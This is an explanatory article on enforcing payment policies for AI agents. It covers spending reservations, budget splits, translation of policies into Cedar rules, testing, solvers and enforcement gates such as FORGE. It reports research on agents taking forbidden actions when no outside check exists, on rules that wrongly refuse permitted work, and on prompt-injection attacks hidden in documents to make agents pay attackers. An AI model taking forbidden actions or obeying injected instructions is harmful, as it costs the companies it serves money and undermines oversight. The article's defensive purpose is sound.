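The lock lasts only for the check and the reservation, so other payments don't have to wait for the bank. If the company runs several copies of the gate, they must all use the same record, because two copies with separate totals would each allow €20,000.

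When the bank confirms the payment, the gate marks the reservation as paid. If the bank rejects it, the gate cancels the reservation and the €900 becomes available again. It is harder to handle a payment when the bank never responds, perhaps because the connection failed, since the bank may have paid it or may never have received it.

The company keeps such a reservation until the bank's system or the next bank statement shows whether the payment went out. If the company cancelled it after ten minutes and the payment had gone out, the total would be €900 too low and the agent could exceed the limit. If reservations never ended, a few failed connections could use up a vendor's allowance for 30 days, so a member of the finance team investigates any reservation still open after two working days.

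If the gate retries the payment with a new reference, the bank may pay twice. The gate therefore reuses the original reference, known as an idempotency key, so the bank can recognise the second request as a repeat. The retry also uses the existing reservation, so the gate counts the €900 only once. A payment that the gate reserves just before midnight counts towards that day's total, even if the bank pays it the next morning.

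PayPal's gateway, as Sasidharan and colleagues describe it, records the cost of a request only after the language model has responded, because the price depends on the length of the response. Requests that run at the same time can therefore each pass the check before their costs are counted, and together exceed the limit. The excess is likely to be small when a request costs a few cents. A supplier payment can be thousands of times larger, but its amount is known in advance, so the company can reserve that amount against the limit before paying.

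### A daily budget in APEX

*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which software agents pay for access to data through a simulation of India's UPI payment system. Each request may cost up to $10, and the daily budget is $100. Before accepting a payment, the prototype adds the amount to the total of payments already completed that day and refuses the payment if the sum exceeds the budget. Unpaid bills don't count toward the total.

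The budget worked as intended. In the normal scenario, the agent sent 20 requests per trial, and APEX allowed the first ten and blocked the rest. When the agent repeated a payment with the same idempotency key, APEX returned the original result instead of paying again. Across all six scenarios, the budget reduced total spending from $550 to $400. This 27% reduction depends entirely on how many requests the test sent after the money ran out, so it can't be used to estimate how much a company would save.

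APEX counts completed payments but not those in progress. It records each payment in a database transaction, which helps prevent conflicting updates. But if the budget check happens before that transaction begins, two simultaneous requests could both pass, as in the €900 example. Uddin and colleagues state that their prototype, which runs on a single machine, does not reflect competition between requests in a distributed system, and leave that problem to future work. A setting in each request also determines whether the prototype applies the spending policy. This is convenient for comparing results, but a live gate must not accept such a setting from the agent.

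### Dividing a budget among agents

An agent that starts helper agents may need to give each of them money to spend. If it has a €20,000 limit and copies that limit to two helpers, the three agents can spend €60,000 in total. It has to split its limit instead, so that it can no longer spend whatever it gives a helper. If it gives its helpers €8,000 and €5,000, it keeps €7,000.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) applies this rule in a Python library for controlling agents. Its budgets cover tool calls, dollars and tokens (the small pieces of text by which language model providers bill). When one agent hands work to another, Concordat subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget, and it doesn't let an agent with a limit give another agent an unlimited allowance.

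Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent with €20,000 that gave a helper −€5,000 would have been left with 20,000 − (−5,000) = €25,000. The two allowances still add up to €20,000, so a test that only compared the sum before and after the split would have missed the error. Version 0.0.3 also let agents continue after they had used up their dollar budget. Version 0.0.4 fixed both problems and requires every amount to be finite and at least zero.

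A payment gate can have the same weakness wherever it subtracts amounts. If it recorded a credit note as a payment of −€3,000, the vendor's total would fall by €3,000. Rule (a) prevents this by requiring a positive amount, and the company's treatment of refunds keeps them from lowering the total.

Concordat has no information about the dollar cost of a tool call, so the application that uses it has to charge that amount to the budget. If the application doesn't charge a payment, the budget stays unchanged. For supplier payments, the gate should therefore make the charge as part of the reservation.

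Splitting the daily budget can also leave one helper with €6,000 unspent while another has to stop for lack of €500. The parent can recover the unspent money only after the first helper has stopped and the bank has settled its last payment. Splitting the budget also doesn't enforce the vendor limit, because two helpers could each pay the same vendor €4,000. The invented company keeps its totals whole and makes every helper reserve from the same record. It would give a helper its own allowance only to set a tighter limit for a particular job.

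### When counting works better than adding amounts

Some rules limit how many times something may happen. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a finance agent that has to make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves in advance a recipient and one alternative for each payment, and a rule that at most one payment may switch to its alternative. The payer later decides that the payment of 12 should switch, but the payments fall due before the system that releases them can verify this decision, and an attacker has taken control of the agent.

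One safeguard is to limit the total amount that may go to alternative recipients. This limit has to be at least 12, the size of the largest payment, because the payer may need to send that payment to its alternative recipient. The attacker can then send the 12 to its original recipient, who should no longer receive it, and send the three payments of 4 to their alternatives, which also total 12 and so fit within the limit. All 24 units go to the wrong recipients.

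The other safeguard is to allow only one payment to an alternative recipient. The attacker can still send the payment of 12 to its original recipient and redirect one payment of 4, which puts 16 units at risk. No safeguard could reduce this further without more information. The payer has approved a plan that corrects only one of the small payments, so the system has to allow it and cannot detect that a different plan is now the right one.

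For n payments and up to q corrections, where each alternative has the same amount as the original, Zheng and colleagues give the largest possible loss under each safeguard:

```
Amount limit:  H + K
Count limit:   H + S

H = sum of the q largest payments
K = largest sum of other payments that does not exceed H
S = sum of the q largest payments among the others
```

In the example, H is 12, K is 12 and S is 4. Counting helps when several small payments fit into the space that the amount limit leaves for a large one. It makes no difference when all payments are equal or when at least half of them may change. Zheng and colleagues prove that the reduction cannot exceed (n − 2q) / (2(n − q)), which is one third for four payments and one correction. Their example reaches this maximum, since the fall from 24 to 16 is a reduction of one third.

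The gains in their tests were smaller. One test used transaction amounts from an IBM simulator, with invented recipients and corrections. In batches of 16 to 64 payments, where a quarter of the payments could change, counting reduced the worst-case loss by 16% to 17%. With a second set of amounts, the reduction was 10% to 13%. With one correction allowed, the reduction in the simulator data was 2.6% for batches of 32 and 1.3% for batches of 64. When the researchers kept the original payment sequences of the second set, the reduction was 2.69%. These figures compare the largest losses an attacker could cause, so they do not estimate actual fraud losses.

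The analysis also assumes that the attacker can use every payment the payer approved but cannot forge approvals or alter the counter. All payments must draw on the same counter, and reissuing the agent's credentials must not reset it. The most important assumption is that payments cannot be delayed until the system has determined which recipients are current. Zheng and colleagues note that AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, restricts overlapping payment authorisations, so the situation may not arise there.

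Zheng and colleagues recommend checking the current plan whenever there is time, because checking before every payment would reduce the loss in their model to zero. The invented company can do this by reading the vendor's bank account from the vendor file when it releases the payment. A company that has to approve alternative accounts in advance, perhaps before a long holiday, can use an ordinary counter, which they found gives the same protection as ActWithin if it is set to the right number.

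## Translating policies with language models and testing the result

An engineer at the invented company wrote rules (a) to (e) in Cedar by hand, which is probably the quickest method for five rules. An organisation with several hundred policy sentences has more reason to let a language model write the first draft. Either way, a rule can compile and run but still allow something the policy forbids, so somebody has to test it against the policy.

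### Hand coding and model-assisted translation

Hand-written rules are a poor standard for judging a model's rules because many of them are faulty too, as Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues found in *Reparo* (2026). They collected 228 public software projects that use Cedar, Rego or OpenFGA and ran each language's official validator on the developers' own policies. The validators rejected 55.7% of 3,890 Cedar statements, 52.7% of 15,131 Rego policies and 40.6% of 360 OpenFGA models. These are shares of statements, policies and models rather than projects, so a few large projects could account for many of the failures. Some failures also had nothing to do with the rules, such as four files in a popular monitoring platform that failed only because a small configuration file was missing.

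Yu and colleagues compared hand-written rules with rules produced by language models in a test of NOMOS, the program that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. An airline's customer-service agent completed 42.8% of its tasks with 16 hand-written rules, 47.6% with 10 rules from a small model on a local server, and 46.4% with 14 rules from a large commercial model. The test had only 50 tasks, too few to establish which method is better, but hand-written rules showed no advantage. The commercial model's translation cost $1.02.

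Yu and colleagues also counted violations using the hand-written airline rules and a similar set for a retailer. An audit of 160 tool calls found that two of the retailer's clauses were incompletely coded. One missed a refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card. A company that codes its rules by hand therefore doesn't need a translation pipeline, but it does need the same tests.

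### From a policy sentence to a rule in five stages

The simplest way to use a model is to paste in the policy and ask for code. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) instead split the work into stages so that a program or a person can check each result.

The first stage breaks the text into single statements and extracts their parts. In Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's example, a sentence that lets nurses read prescriptions but not change them becomes one permission and one prohibition, each of which names both the nurses and the prescriptions. For rule (a) of the invented company, the extracted parts would be:

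```
decision:   allow
actor:      agent
action:     release a payment alone
object:     payment
condition:  amount up to 2,000 euros, vendor approved,
            invoice, order and receipt match
```

In the second stage, a program compares these parts with the organisation's vocabulary, a list of the actors, actions, objects and fields that exist in its systems. If the actor, action or object is missing from the list, the pipeline stops and reports the gap. The company's first draft let the agent pay "normal suppliers". No field in the vendor file has that name, so the vocabulary check could have sent the phrase back to the finance team before anyone wrote code for it.

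The third stage generates the rule. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's model writes it in Rego. They give the model the vocabulary along with the extracted parts, which discourages it from inventing fields. Two other research groups don't let the model write code. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) have the model fill in a fixed form, which an ordinary program converts into rules. A grammar limits the model to words that fit the form. All outputs compiled with the grammar, while 32 of 714 (4.5%) failed to compile without it. The grammar didn't make the rules more accurate, and it cannot express quantities, so the form would need an extension to hold "up to €2,000".

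NOMOS restricts the model further. For each clause, the model picks named conditions from a list, such as "the user has not confirmed", and chooses the tools they apply to. It does this five times, and the program keeps the choices made in a majority of the runs. The list had 34 conditions for three customer-service domains, and a person had to program each condition first.

The fourth stage compiles the rule and sends any error message back to the model for another attempt. The message seems essential. Mostofa and colleagues found that a model repaired 49 of 51 faulty policies when it was given the validator's error messages, but none when it was given three similar valid policies instead of the messages.

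The fifth stage of Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's pipeline runs tests that the pipeline generates from the extracted parts. A positive test is a request that the rule should allow, and a negative test is one it should refuse.

### What "correct" means in the published results

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy tried the pipeline on 372 access-control statements from a research dataset and compared it with a single prompt to the same model. The pipeline produced a correct rule for 50.3% of the statements, against 15.3% for the single prompt. A rule counted as correct if it compiled, met a style checker's standards and passed one positive and one negative test.

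Most of the difference comes from statements for which the single prompt produced no code. It returned a rule for only 77 of the 372, and a differently worded prompt might have returned many more. On those 77 statements, the pipeline got 90.9% right and the single prompt 74.0%. The pipeline rejected 166 statements because it found no clear actor, action or object, although the people who labelled the dataset had identified all three in each. In a company, a person would handle these, which takes time but is safer than using a wrong rule.

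Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe four errors that a compiler does not detect.

| Error | Their example | The same error in a payment policy |
|---|---|---|
| The rule for a prohibition is missing | The code refuses by default but contains no active prohibition | Agents cannot apply bank changes until someone adds a broad permit |
| A condition disappears | "For their team" is lost | The agent may pay any vendor, not only approved ones |
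| The actor is too broad | "The assigned nurse" becomes any nurse | Any manager may approve, not only the one responsible for the budget |
| There is no default refusal | A request that matches no rule gets no answer | The gate lets the payment through because nobody refused it |

The pipeline handled the first two errors better, but the test had few examples of each. The single prompt coded 3 of 8 prohibitions correctly, and the pipeline coded 7. The single prompt kept the ownership condition, such as "their own records", in two of five statements, and the pipeline kept it in all five. The pipeline has dedicated checks for ownership words and for status words such as "pending", but none for amounts, dates or running totals.

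The tests also depend partly on the rules they check. If a positive test lacks a field that the generated rule requires, the pipeline reads the value from the rule and adds it to the test. For example, if the model had wrongly limited rule (a) to German vendors, the pipeline would make the test vendor German, and the rule would pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that their definition of correctness does not establish that a rule means the same as the original sentence.

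Their earlier version of the tool shows how much a score can depend on the tests. As reported in *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026), it accepted 389 of 485 statements from the same dataset, and 371 of the resulting rules compiled. Of those 371, 82.2% passed the positive test when a language model wrote the tests, but only 62.1% of the same rules passed when a fixed procedure generated them. Pass rates on the negative tests were 98.9% and 97.1% respectively, but a rule that refuses everything would also pass every negative test.

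Mostofa and colleagues made the tests more independent of the rule. One set of language models wrote each project's access policy from its code, comments and documentation, without seeing the developers' policy. Models from other companies then wrote test requests from the same material. Where the material supported both outcomes, they wrote two requests that differed in a single fact, one that should be allowed and one that should be refused. This design is better because a policy that refuses everything would wrongly refuse the first request.

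| Language | Decisions that agreed with the tests | Sampled tests that reviewers found correct | Tests that depend on six or more conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 98.2–99.6% | 96.9% | Under 3% |
| Cedar | 82.0–86.5% | 93.1% | 36.6% |
| Rego | 76.3–80.2% | 91.5% | 35.8% |

After repairs, 99% to 100% of the generated policies passed validation, so passing is weak evidence that a policy makes the right decisions. Agreement probably varied more with the number of conditions than with the policy language, because most OpenFGA decisions depended on at most one condition. Payment rules are closer to the harder cases, since rule (a) alone tests the currency, two limits on the amount, the vendor's status and the matching documents.

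Two features of the method may make the agreement look better than it was. First, a model re-examined tests that conflicted with the policy, but not tests that matched a wrong policy. Some of the conflicting tests were indeed mistaken. In a bookstore's code, for example, one test expected a publisher to be denied access to another publisher's book, but a comment in the code recorded an exception for him. Second, even both sets of tests combined exercised only 71% to 75% of the Cedar rules.

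### Translating the rules back into English

A test checks one request at a time. A person can compare the whole rule with the policy, but few finance directors can read Cedar, so Habib and colleagues translate each rule back into English. A program uses a template to write the rule as a sentence, and a separate call to a language model judges whether the original policy sentence states that rule. If it doesn't, a person receives the rule, both sentences and a one-line reason.

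Structural checks miss errors of this kind. Habib and colleagues report that their earlier system ran five such checks, such as checking that no rule both allows and denies the same access. They took 120 correct rules and broadened the object in each, for example from a patient's identification number to the patient's whole record. The five checks caught only 11 of the altered rules (9.2%), because a rule about the wrong object is still well formed. Back-translation caught 109 (90.8%). In a wider trial with six kinds of planted error, back-translation caught 94.6% of 650 errors. It caught every swap of a permission and a prohibition but missed 13.3% of wrong actions.

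Real errors are a harder test, because nobody knows in advance where they are. Habib and colleagues checked the system's output for all 714 sentences and found errors in 31. Back-translation and a few simple checks flagged 75 sentences (10.5%) for human review, including 26 of the 31. In three of the five they missed, the output had lost a condition, which in a payment policy could be the words "approved vendor". With a judge from another model family, the same method caught 24 of the 31. The two judges together missed four.

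The system's overall score of 95.7% faithful to the source includes rules with minor problems, such as a name that is slightly too general. Only 77.0% of the rules had no problem. In a payment policy, a name that is too general can by itself make a rule wrong. The authors marked the rules themselves with a language model's help, but they did not see which system had produced each rule. The texts came from a health-record system, a course-registration system and a conference system.

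Translated back, the company's rule (a) reads: "The agent may release a payment alone if it is in euros, more than zero and at most €2,000.00, the vendor is approved, and the documents match." The finance director can check that against the rule sheet in a few seconds. But she can't tell from the sentence whether the amount includes VAT, because that depends on how the gate fills in `amountCents`. The company therefore prints each field's definition under the sentence.

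### Rules that block the wrong calls

A translated rule can also be too strict. NOMOS has two safeguards against this, and the first needs only the rule, the list of tools and two tables that a person prepares. One table lists which tools can make a condition true, and the other lists which arguments a condition reads. Before a rule goes into service, the program runs these checks:

| Check | What the program does if it fails |
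|---|---|
| Can any available tool satisfy the condition? | Rejects the rule |
| Does the rule block the tool that would satisfy it? | Removes that tool from the rule |
| Does each tool have the argument that the condition reads? | Removes the tools that don't |
| Does a demand for confirmation apply to tools that only read data? | Limits it to tools that change something |

The second check removes the deadlock in which a customer has to authenticate before using the tools that authenticate customers. Together with merging duplicates and dropping drafts without majority support, the checks reduced the airline's 79 drafts to ten rules and the retailer's 53 to five. Yu and colleagues then ran the process on a second set of drafts without any of the checks or the majority vote, and eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could never work. The checks cover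 only one rule at a time, so they can miss two rules that each block the tool the other needs.

The second safeguard is replay, in which the rules are run over recorded conversations before they can block anything. For each rule and tool, the program counts how often the rule would have refused a call in a conversation where the agent completed its task. A telephone company's policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The translated rule instead blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue. It passed every structural check, but replay showed that it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition, applied to reactivating a phone line, would have refused none of 44 calls. Yu and colleagues could therefore remove the faulty half of the rule and keep the rest.

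They set the alarm to go off when a rule refused 90% of calls, and no airline or retail rule did. The closest refused five of six bookings, mostly because the agent had made several changes after a single "yes" from the customer. Replay cannot show whether such a refusal is right, because the agent may have completed its task and still broken the policy.

In tests on τ²-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service conversations, the share of data-changing tool calls that broke the hand-written rules fell sharply when the finished rules were enforced.

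| | Airline | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Violations without the gate | 66.3% (234 of 353 calls) | 30.8% (188 of 611) |
| Violations with the gate | 2.6% (3 of 116) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |
| The same, if one "yes" covers several announced changes | 36.8% to 2.6% | 13.6% to 5.3% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% to 47.6% | 52.4% to 50.2% |

The airline agent made a third as many changes with the gate, so part of the improvement came from the agent doing less. It still completed a larger share of its tasks, perhaps because it could try a permitted route after a refusal, though a difference of this size could be due to chance. For the retailer, 21 of the 40 remaining violations were of two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules.

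Yu and colleagues also found false refusals. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic-economy flights but lets those passengers pay for a better cabin. The translated rule blocked both. Comparing it with the hand-written rules didn't expose the error, because those contained the same one.

These percentages come from customer-service tasks and don't measure how well the method handles supplier invoices. A smaller trial, which used a simulated bank account from the test suite AgentDojo, is closer to that use. The attacks hid instructions in documents to make the agent pay an attacker or change the customer's details. Without the gate, 46.5% of 288 attacks succeeded, and with three translated rules none did. In eight cases, however, the agent followed the attacker's instruction but sent the money to someone the customer had paid before, which the rules allowed. The rules also blocked payment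 of a genuine bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. Yu and colleagues wrote the bank's policy themselves. They have published every rule but haven't released their program.

### A test plan for the company's five rules

The company asks the accounts payable manager to write the expected results from the rule sheet before she sees any code. If the engineer took the expected results from the code, the tests would repeat the code's mistakes, as with the German vendor.

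She starts at the boundaries because a wrong comparison sign changes the result only there. The tests below come in pairs, and every other condition holds in each test.

| Rule | At the limit | Just past it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | €2,000.00: agent releases alone | €2,000.01: gate asks a person |
| (a) | €0.01: agent releases alone | €0.00: refused |
| (b) | €25,000.00, signed by accounts payable manager: released | €25,000.01, same signature: held |
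| (b) | €100,000.00, signed by finance director: released | €100,000.01, same signature: held |
| (c) | Approver changed the bank details 90 days ago: signature refused | 91 days ago: signature counts |
| (d) | €18,500.00 released today, €1,500.00 requested: agent releases alone | €1,500.01 requested: gate asks a person |
| (d) | €3,200.00 to the vendor in 30 days, €1,800.00 requested: agent releases alone | €1,800.01 requested: gate asks a person |

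The phrase "in the last 90 days" in the rule sheet leaves unclear whether a change made exactly 90 days ago counts. Nobody noticed this until the test required an expected result, and the company then decided that such a change counts. The gate calculates the 90 days and the running totals before it calls Cedar, so these tests have to run through the gate.

The next tests include at least one request that each prohibition should block, paired with a request that differs in one fact and should succeed. For rule (c), the manager tries to approve a €12,000 payment that her own agent requested. In the paired test, a site engineer requested the payment. For rule (e), the agent tries to apply a change of bank details. In the paired test, it only proposes the change.

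The test for rule (e) also checks that Cedar names that rule as the reason for the refusal. Cedar refuses by default, so a test that checked only the result would pass even without the prohibition, which is the first error in Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's list.

The engineer then checks whether the tests are good enough by deliberately putting faults into the rules, one at a time, and rerunning all the tests after each one. At least one test should fail for each fault. This technique, called mutation testing, checks the company's tests in the same way that the planted errors checked back-translation.

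| Planted fault | Test that should fail |
|---|---|
| `<` instead of `<=` in rule (a) | €2,000.00 |
| 2000000 instead of 200000 in rule (a) | €2,000.01 |
| `containsAny` instead of `containsAll` in rule (b) | €100,000.01 with one signature |
| Test for an approved vendor deleted from rule (a) | None so far |
| Test for the requester deleted from rule (c) | Manager approves her own agent's request |
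| Prohibition in rule (e) deleted | Agent applies a bank change, if the test checks the reason |

The fourth fault survives because the tests so far include only approved vendors. The manager adds a €100 invoice from an unapproved vendor, which the gate should send to a person. A planted fault can also survive because it changes no decision. For example, replacing `> 0` with `>= 1` makes no difference to an amount in whole cents, so no test can detect the change or needs to.

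Finally, the company replays last quarter's payments. At 600 invoices a month, that is 1,800 real cases, including combinations of facts that nobody would have thought to invent. The engineer gives the gate each payment with the facts as they stood at the time, because a vendor that is approved now may not have been approved in July. The engineer runs the payments in date order and counts toward the totals for rule (d) only those that the gate would have let the agent release alone.

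The manager looks first at payments that went out but the gate would have refused outright. Each one points to either a fault in the rules or a breach of policy that nobody noticed. Then she looks at payments that staff stopped or corrected but the agent would have released. She also checks how many payments would need a person's approval. If every cleaning invoice goes to a person because nobody records a goods receipt for cleaning, the company may want the site manager to confirm the work in the system instead.

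The log of bank-detail changes is still new, so the replay covers rule (c) only where someone has reconstructed the history. The 1,800 ordinary payments may also contain no fraud, which makes replay much better at finding payments the rules wrongly refuse than ones they wrongly allow. So the company adds known bad cases from earlier years, such as duplicate invoices and split purchases.

### Questions for a solver

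All these tests together try a few thousand requests, but the rules have to be right for every amount, person and vendor. A solver, which Cedar's analysis already uses to compare old and new rules, can cover all of them at once. The company gives it the rules together with the opposite of what it hopes is true, and the solver looks for values that satisfy both. To find out whether anyone can approve their own request, the company would ask:

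```
Find a person, a payment and a context such that
    the rules allow the person to approve the payment, and
    payment.requestedFor contains person.accountable.
```

With rule (c) as written, no such values exist, and the solver proves this for every possible person and payment. If someone deletes the line that tests for the requester, the solver returns an example, such as a manager who requested a payment and may now approve it. Even people who can't read the rules can judge whether the payment in the example should go through.

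The company can check in the same way whether an agent can ever apply a bank change or release more than €2,000 alone. It can also look for rules that never apply to any request, which are often caused by typing errors. Yu and colleagues describe a system by Mondl and colleagues in which a language model translates policies into Cedar rules and Cedar's analyser checks for rules that have no effect or conflict with each other. Margrave, an older research tool for XACML policies, can run similar checks and list the requests that get different decisions under two versions of a policy.

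A language model is also useful for that comparison. The model translates the rule sheet using the same field names as the engineer, but without seeing the engineer's code. The analyser then looks for a payment that the two versions treat differently, and the finance director decides which version is right. This finds mistakes that only one translator made. It would not have found the airline's cabin error, because the hand-written and translated rules both contained it.

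A proof of this kind cannot establish that the rules as written match the intended policy. If the finance team intended the €2,000 limit to include VAT but the gate fills `amountCents` with the amount before tax, the solver will still prove that the agent never releases more than 200,000 cents on its own. If the person who writes the question for the solver makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the rule, the proof will also succeed even though the rule is wrong.

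A solver can also reason only about the data in the request. Rule (b) requires the finance director and the chief financial officer to sign payments above €100,000, but the gate sends Cedar a list of roles rather than people. If the board names the chief financial officer as substitute while the finance director is on leave, one person could sign in both roles and release €150,000. The company cannot ask the solver about this, because nothing in the request shows how many people signed. It adds that number and changes the last line of rule (b):

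```
// any amount: both signatures, from two different people
(context.approvedAs.containsAll(["finance-director", "cfo"]) &&
 context.signerCount >= 2)
```

The solver can now prove that no payment above €100,000 goes out with fewer than two signers, provided the gate counts people rather than logins.

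## Where the check runs and which facts it trusts

The tests and proofs so far assume that the invented company's rules run before every payment and receive accurate data. Whether they do depends on where the company puts the check and where the check gets its data.

### Four places for the same limit

Rule (a) lets the agent release up to €2,000 on its own. The company could write that limit into the agent's instructions, ask a second model to judge each payment, check the rule in a gate between the agent and its tools, or set the limit in the accounting system or at the bank.

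| Place | Cost | What it covers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | A few sentences of text | Everything the agent does, including what it writes to suppliers | The model overlooks the limit or follows text in an invoice instead |
| Second model | One more model call per payment | Odd cases that no rule describes | It answers the same case differently on different days, or repeats the first model's mistake |
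| Gate | Engineering work and connections to the company's records | Every tool call that passes through it | The agent reaches the bank by another route, or the gate receives false facts |
| Accounting system or bank | Setting up and updating whatever limits the product offers | The accounting system covers payments made through it; the bank covers every payment from the account | The accounting system misses payments made directly at the bank; the bank sees no order, receipt or requester |

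A company should probably use several of these at once, but it still has to decide which one it relies on to stop a forbidden payment.

### What models do without an outside check

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 12 models on office tasks such as approving a payment or sharing a customer's record. The models could look up the simulated company's policies and records, but the company's software lacked the relevant check, so a forbidden action went through if the model tried it. Each task had a permitted and a forbidden version. In one pair, an accounts payable supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. Her standing limit is 100,000, but a separate notice lowers it to 50,000. The notice already applies in the forbidden version and takes effect later in the permitted one. An agent that reads only the standing limit would approve the payment in both versions.

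In runs from November 2026, the models avoided the forbidden action in 88.0% of the forbidden cases and completed 90.4% of the permitted ones. They got both cases in a pair right 79.1% of the time. The table shows six of the 12 models.

| Model | Avoided the forbidden action | Completed the permitted task | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 99.1% | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| GPT 6 Astra | 99.1% | 84.2% | 83.3% |
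| Gemini 4 | 98.2% | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.3% | 92.7% | 89.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.1% | 83.8% | 76.0% |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 62.7% | 90.6% | 56.3% |

If ten of the invented company's 600 monthly payments broke a rule, about one of the ten would go out each month at the average rate, and about one a year with the two most cautious models. Those two models would also leave more genuine work undone. Zhao and Lin say their rates do not estimate the risk in real companies. In a separate test, their automatic scoring missed 12 of 170 harmful cases, so some forbidden actions may have gone uncounted.

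A second experiment, with six models and 27 tasks, removed the record that determined whether the action was permitted. The models went ahead in 10.3% of these runs, compared with 3.5% when the record was present and showed that the action was not permitted. Four privacy tasks produced 61 of the 100 failures. Three of them required a complete running count, and in one of those the models went ahead in 26 of 36 runs although part of the count was missing. Outside these four tasks, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Rule (d) also depends on running totals, so the company has a particular reason not to rely on the agent to apply it.

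Just telling a model to ask first doesn't seem to work well either. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave three models from different companies the same prompt, which required approval before any dangerous operation. The operations were computer tasks such as deleting files, not payments. The models judged 150 cases five times each and allowed 78.1% of the dangerous ones. This figure counts "ask for confirmation" as allowing the operation, because Jing assumes that an agent working alone would confirm its own request. Fewer dangerous operations would have gone through if a person had answered those requests.

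Jing's results are also relevant to the second-model option, because the models only judged proposed operations without carrying them out. Five answers to the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model, even at the setting meant to minimise random variation. An answer cost $0.22 on average, so judging 600 invoices a month would cost about $130. The company could afford that, but it would find it harder to explain to a supplier why the judge held an invoice that it would have passed on another day.

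A judge can also overlook evidence. In *LEANGUARD*, a language model looked for policy violations by customer-service agents. When the researchers audited 88 conversations it had flagged, they found that it had overlooked the records in some of its objections, including 18 objections to switching on roaming for customers whose phones were abroad. A second model is therefore more useful for noticing oddities than for deciding who gets paid. The invented company's checker already has that role, since it can hold a payment but never release one.

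### What a gate and a sandbox add

Jing then put a gate outside the model and an operating-system sandbox behind the gate. The sandbox restricts what a program can change on the computer, regardless of the gate's decision. The table gives the results for 117 attacks and 54 harmless tasks.

| Set-up | Attacks that got through | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that matches the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
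| Full gate | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full gate and sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox alone produced the last reduction, from 30.8% to 7.7%. Jing calculated the 7.7% by simulating the sandbox. When he ran attacks against the real sandbox, five of the 66 that could be evaluated succeeded (7.6%), but they were not the five the simulation had predicted. The overall rate is therefore more trustworthy than any claim about which attacks the sandbox stops.

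All the refusals of harmless tasks also came from the sandbox, because the gate allowed work in folders that the sandbox blocked. A payment system can have the same problem. If the gate resets its daily limit at midnight head-office time and the bank resets its limit at midnight in another time zone, the bank may reject payments that the gate has allowed.

A gate probably works better for payments than for commands, because a payment call states the invoice and the amount in separate fields. A programmer can write the same command in many ways, and a gate that reads text may recognise only some of them.

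### How FORGE reaches a verdict

Jing's gate mainly checks the proposed operation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate called FORGE that also checks what led to it. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as an event in an event graph, and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Because nobody can see which parts of a conversation a model used, FORGE links each new output to everything the model had received. The extra links can cause unnecessary refusals, but if a real link were missing, the gate could allow an operation it should refuse.

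FORGE uses Datalog for its rules. A company might want a person to approve any payment that outside text could have influenced. In FORGE's notation, the rules would be:

```
// An event is tainted if it comes from outside...
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).

// ...or depends on a tainted event.
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).

// Refuse a tainted payment that nobody has approved.
Deny(a) :- Payment(a), Tainted(a), not HasApproval(a).
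```

The part before `:-` is true if everything after it is true. Suppose an agent reads an invoice, looks up the vendor and then proposes a payment. The invoice is untrusted input, so the first rule marks it as tainted. The lookup depends on the invoice and the payment depends on both, so the second rule marks them too, however many steps separate them from the invoice. If the records contain no approval, the third rule derives `Deny`.

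FORGE carries out the check in this order:

1. It intercepts the payment call and waits until the event graph includes everything that led to it.
2. It gathers facts about the call, the history and the user, whose identity the rule engine verifies from a login token, certificate or key.
3. The engine derives everything that follows from the rules and facts.
4. If the result includes `Deny`, FORGE blocks the call and tells the agent why. If it includes `Allow` and no `Deny`, the call proceeds.
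5. If it includes neither, FORGE applies a default that the company has chosen. For payments, this should be refusal.

With 32 agents running at once, the median check took 0.19 milliseconds inside FORGE and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side, too little for a supplier to notice. The larger delays came when agents retried after a refusal.

Palumbo and colleagues ran FORGE with three models on all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks in τ²-bench. Average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. The gains were much larger on tasks where FORGE had blocked a call, probably because the agent learned which rule it had broken and corrected itself. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, fell from 82.5% to 81.0% on the airline tasks.

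Another test came closer to payment approval. Five agents shared a medical research task that required data from a US drug database. Before querying it, an agent needed approval in its current session and had to be acting for a user with the right role. When the rules were only in a prompt, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. The average trial took 67 seconds instead of 59 because agents had to stop and get approval.

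### Tracking where an argument came from

A drawback of the Datalog rules above is that they send every supplier payment to a person, because each one starts with an outside invoice and is therefore tainted. Palumbo and colleagues compared a policy this broad with one that checks where each argument came from. They used AgentDojo, whose attacks hide instructions in what the agent reads, and reminded the agent of the user's request throughout.

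| Policy in the gate | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| No consequential action once the agent has read outside text | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Check the origin of the action and its arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% |

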